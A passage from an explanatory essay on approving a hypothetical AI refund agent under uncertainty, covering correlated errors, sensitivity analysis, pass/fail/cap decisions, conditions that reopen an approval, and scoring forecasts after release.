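Errors can also be linked because they come from the same data. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the NRC, devotes an appendix to this problem. A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, estimates the likelihood of accidents such as damage to a reactor's core. Suppose analysts estimate the failure probability of two identical valves from one uncertain set of records, and the true figure is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.009. Squaring the average, 0.005, gives 25 double failures per million. But both valves have the same true figure, so the correct result is the average of 1 and 81 per million,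 which is 41. The shop would make the same mistake if it added a second reviewer with the same training and assumed that the two would miss different things.

### Choosing what to test next

The shop can estimate how common the bad combinations are by drawing all three values at random from their ranges many times. If every value in a range is equally likely and the draws are independent, about 22 per cent of the combinations produce more than 30 uncaught failures. If simulator error and reviewer performance worsen together, about 32 per cent do.

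The shop can use the same draws to find which assumption contributes most to the uncertainty. For each assumption, it calculates how much the variance of the forecast would fall, on average, if the shop knew the true value. With independent draws, the reduction is 58 per cent for the reviewers, 27 per cent for the simulator and 12 per cent for the number of requests. *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* lists this among the main uses of such calculations, since they identify where new data would reduce uncertainty most.

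The shop should also consider what each test costs and whether it could cap the number of requests the agent handles instead of testing. Testing the reviewers is expensive, but they contribute most of the uncertainty, so the shop runs a larger trial. It plants 1,500 errors among copies of past payments and gives the reviewers the heavier workload they would face if real failures were 1.4 times the simulated number. The result therefore includes the effect of a weaker agent on the reviewers.

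The reviewers catch 1,365 of the errors, or 91 per cent, and the plausible range narrows to between 89.5 and 92.5 per cent. The share of combinations above the limit falls from 22 to about 5 per cent. The worst combination still gives 38 uncaught failures, but if the shop caps the agent at a million requests a month, the worst case becomes

1,000,000 × 0.0002 × 1.4 × (1 − 0.895) = 29.4,

and the agent passes throughout the plausible ranges. Without the larger trial, the same cap would have left the worst case at 39.

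### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When it fits | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The result stays within the limit for every plausible combination | Not justified without a cap, because the worst case is 38 |
| Fail | Even favourable values exceed the limit | Justified if the agent had failed 10 times in 10,000, since the best case would be 43 |
| Pass for a narrower use | The result stays within the limit under stated restrictions | Justified after the larger trial, with a cap of a million requests |
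| Postpone for a named test | A test that the team can run soon could settle the matter | Justified before the larger trial |

A postponement needs a named test, a date and a rule for reading the result. Otherwise the project can drift until someone approves it out of impatience. With a cap of a million requests and *k* at 1.4, the agent passes if reviewers catch at least 89.3 per cent of failures. Before the trial, the shop should write down that the lower end of the new range must reach that figure. A lower end of 89.5 per cent narrowly meets this requirement.

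Drouin and colleagues give nuclear operators similar choices. If uncertainties put an operator's case in doubt, it can redefine what it is asking permission to do, refine the analysis, or add compensating measures or monitoring. The shop's cap is an example of the first option, and its larger trial is an example of the second. As a compensating measure, the shop could delay large refunds by a day to give customers and banks time to report mistakes. It would have to measure how many mistakes the delay prevents before relying on it.

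A pass for a narrower use isn't a waiver, because the shop has evidence that the agent meets the limit with the cap.

Before failing a system, a team should check what will happen without it. If the shop's staff now send 60 payments a month to the wrong account, an agent that would send 38 in the worst case would still be an improvement, and the limit of 30 may be stricter than the shop intended. Ideally, the team should make this comparison when it sets the limit.

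### Conditions that reopen the decision

An approval depends on a particular model, set of tools, group of users and team of operators, all of which can change within months. In its guidance, the Government Analysis Function asks analysts to record whether their work has a limited lifespan or is valid only under particular conditions. For an AI system, approvers should define each condition by something a specific person can observe, and specify what happens next without another meeting.

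| What changes | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The supplier releases a new version, or the shop edits the agent's instructions | The old version stays in use until the new one has passed the simulated runs |
| The tools | The agent gains access to another payment system or a higher payment limit | The shop writes and runs new scenarios before switching on the access |
| The users | A kind of request that made up less than 1% of the tests exceeds 5% of real requests | People handle those requests until the shop has tested the agent on them |
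| The operators | Reviewers catch less than 89.5% of planted errors over a month | The cap falls to 500,000 requests while the shop finds the cause |

The last condition follows a general rule that an approval should be reopened when an assumption falls outside the range used in the decision. The shop therefore has to keep planting errors after launch. It should plant them at about the same rate as in the trial, because people tend to look harder when errors are common. The approval should also expire after, say, a year, in case something changes that nobody thought to list.

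Software can enforce some of these conditions. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes a prototype that records each safety claim about a component with its measured value, its evidence and the context in which it holds. A digital fingerprint ties the claim to one version of the component. When developers change or combine components, the software recalculates the claims and blocks any release that no longer meets the safety policy. Such a check would prevent anyone at the shop from replacing the tested agent with a newer one unnoticed.

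The rules for combining claims need as much scrutiny as the claims. In one of Zhao's examples, two image classifiers score 0.8 and 0.6 for accuracy under attack, and the suggested "conservative" score for the pair is the lower one, 0.6. But if the combined system is right only when both classifiers are right, its accuracy could be as low as 0.4, because they may fail on different images. Software of this kind also detects changes in files much more easily than changes in customers, so the shop still needs people to watch the requests and the reviewers.

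### Scoring the forecast after release

After release, the shop should compare its forecast with what happened, using the same definition of failure. Like Williams and colleagues, it should also look for kinds of failure missing from its list, such as an agent that pays the right customer twice.

Uncaught failures are hard to count because the reviewers missed them. Some customers will complain that their money never arrived, but others won't notice. The shop can use the planted errors to estimate the number. Suppose that in the first month reviewers catch 91 per cent of the planted errors and 273 real ones. The agent probably failed about 273/0.91 = 300 times, so about 27 failures went uncaught. This estimate is sound only if real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, so the shop should check it against the complaints.

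The result is within the limit of 30, but the simulator predicted 200 failures and the agent made about 300. That puts *k* at 1.5, outside its range of 0.8 to 1.4. A shop that scored each assumption as well as the total would reopen the decision, because a slightly worse month for the reviewers would now exceed the limit.

A single month's count can also fall on the wrong side of the limit by chance. If the true average is 20 uncaught failures a month, there is still about a 15 per cent chance that at least one month in a year will exceed 30. If the true average is 36, nearly one month in five will be at or below 30. A three-month total would then be at or below the equivalent limit of 90 only about one time in twenty, but the shop would have to wait longer for it. The shop could use the total to judge whether it is meeting the limit, and single months to decide when to investigate.

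The scores then help set the ranges for the next release. HM Treasury tells officials to adjust their estimates by the average error in past forecasts, because proposals tend to cost more and deliver less than forecast. If actual failures have been 1.5 times what the simulator predicted, the shop should start the next calculation from 1.5 instead of 1, unless it has found and fixed the cause.

### The objection that the ranges are guesses

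Someone at the shop chose 0.8 to 1.4 as the range for simulator error. Had they chosen 0.8 to 1.6, the capped agent would have failed its worst case. Critics can reasonably say that the method replaces one guess with two, and that its ranges and thousands of random draws make it look more scientific than it is. HM Treasury similarly warns, about a method for valuing flexibility, that estimating probabilities for different scenarios can introduce "spurious accuracy".

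People can also choose ranges to get the answer they want. Saltelli and colleagues describe the temptation to "massage" the uncertainty in the inputs until the output looks acceptable. They quote a definition of pseudo-science as work in which "uncertainties in inputs must be suppressed lest outputs become indeterminate". An opponent of the agent could do the opposite and widen every range until no system would pass. Saltelli and colleagues therefore want a check for both inflated and deflated uncertainties when an analysis informs policy. The shop could have someone outside the project set the ranges before the results are in.

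But a single value is also a guess. If the shop had left simulator error off its list, it would have assumed that *k* was exactly 1, which is less plausible than any range around it. Writing down 0.8 to 1.4 gives critics a specific range to dispute. METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability were useful for the same reason.

The objection is stronger against some results than others. The finding that 22 per cent of combinations are bad depends on the chosen ranges, on treating every value in them as equally likely, and on drawing the values independently. It is useful for deciding what to test next, but the shop shouldn't quote it as the probability of exceeding the limit. A switching value needs much less guesswork, because the shop can calculate that reviewers must catch 85 per cent of failures without choosing a range. A manager who has watched the reviewers work can then say whether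 that is realistic. The 85 per cent figure still depends on the other assumptions, so the shop should show the manager the whole table, including the row where the answer is 98.5 per cent.

Sometimes the range a team can justify is too wide to support the decision it wanted. Suppose the shop has no record of past forecasts and can't rule out that real failures will be ten times as common as simulated ones. If reviewers catch 89.5 per cent of failures, it could still start with 140,000 requests a month, which would keep the worst case at 29.4 uncaught failures a month. The agent would make about 28 failures in the first month if the simulator was right and about 280 if its estimate was ten times too low, so the shop would soon know which was the case.
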